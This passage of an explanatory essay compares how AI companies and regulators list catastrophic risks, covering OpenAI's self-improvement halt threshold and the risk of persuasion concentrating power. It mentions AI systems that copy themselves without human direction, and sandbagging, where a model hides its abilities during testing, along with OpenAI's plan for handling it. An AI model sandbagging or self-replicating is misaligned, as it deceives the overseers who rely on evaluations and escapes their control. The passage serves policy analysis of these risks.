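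People who worry about human extinction think the lists are too narrow to cover the worst outcomes, which is almost the opposite of the complaint from people who worry about bias and jobs. California's threshold puts a disaster that kills 51 people in the same class as one that kills everyone. OpenAI's criteria require a risk to be measurable and to have a plausible path to severe harm, so a danger that nobody can yet describe in detail does not qualify. thezvi calls defending only against detailed scenarios "doomed", especially for AI systems that act and copy themselves without human direction.

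Some severe outcomes might also involve no attack. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give great influence to the companies that decide which positions their models argue for. If a few companies or governments gradually gained lasting control over public opinion this way, they might do so without any single incident that caused 50 deaths.

Defenders of the narrower lists can answer that a measurable threshold gives people a reason to stop at a particular moment, which a vague fear does not. OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because rapid progress could outpace its ability to keep control. One test for the Critical level is whether AI lets the company make a major improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.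 This threshold addresses a possible route to extreme outcomes without requiring a prediction of exactly how they would happen.

The disagreement depends largely on whether warning signs will appear in time, a question the Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask about any proposal. If models become dangerous gradually and in ways that tests can detect, companies can add new risks to their lists as evidence arrives. If the change is sudden, or a model hides its abilities during testing, companies that wait for measurable evidence could add the risk too late. OpenAI has made such hiding, known as sandbagging, a research category. If it suspects sandbagging, it plans either to find a test that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities.
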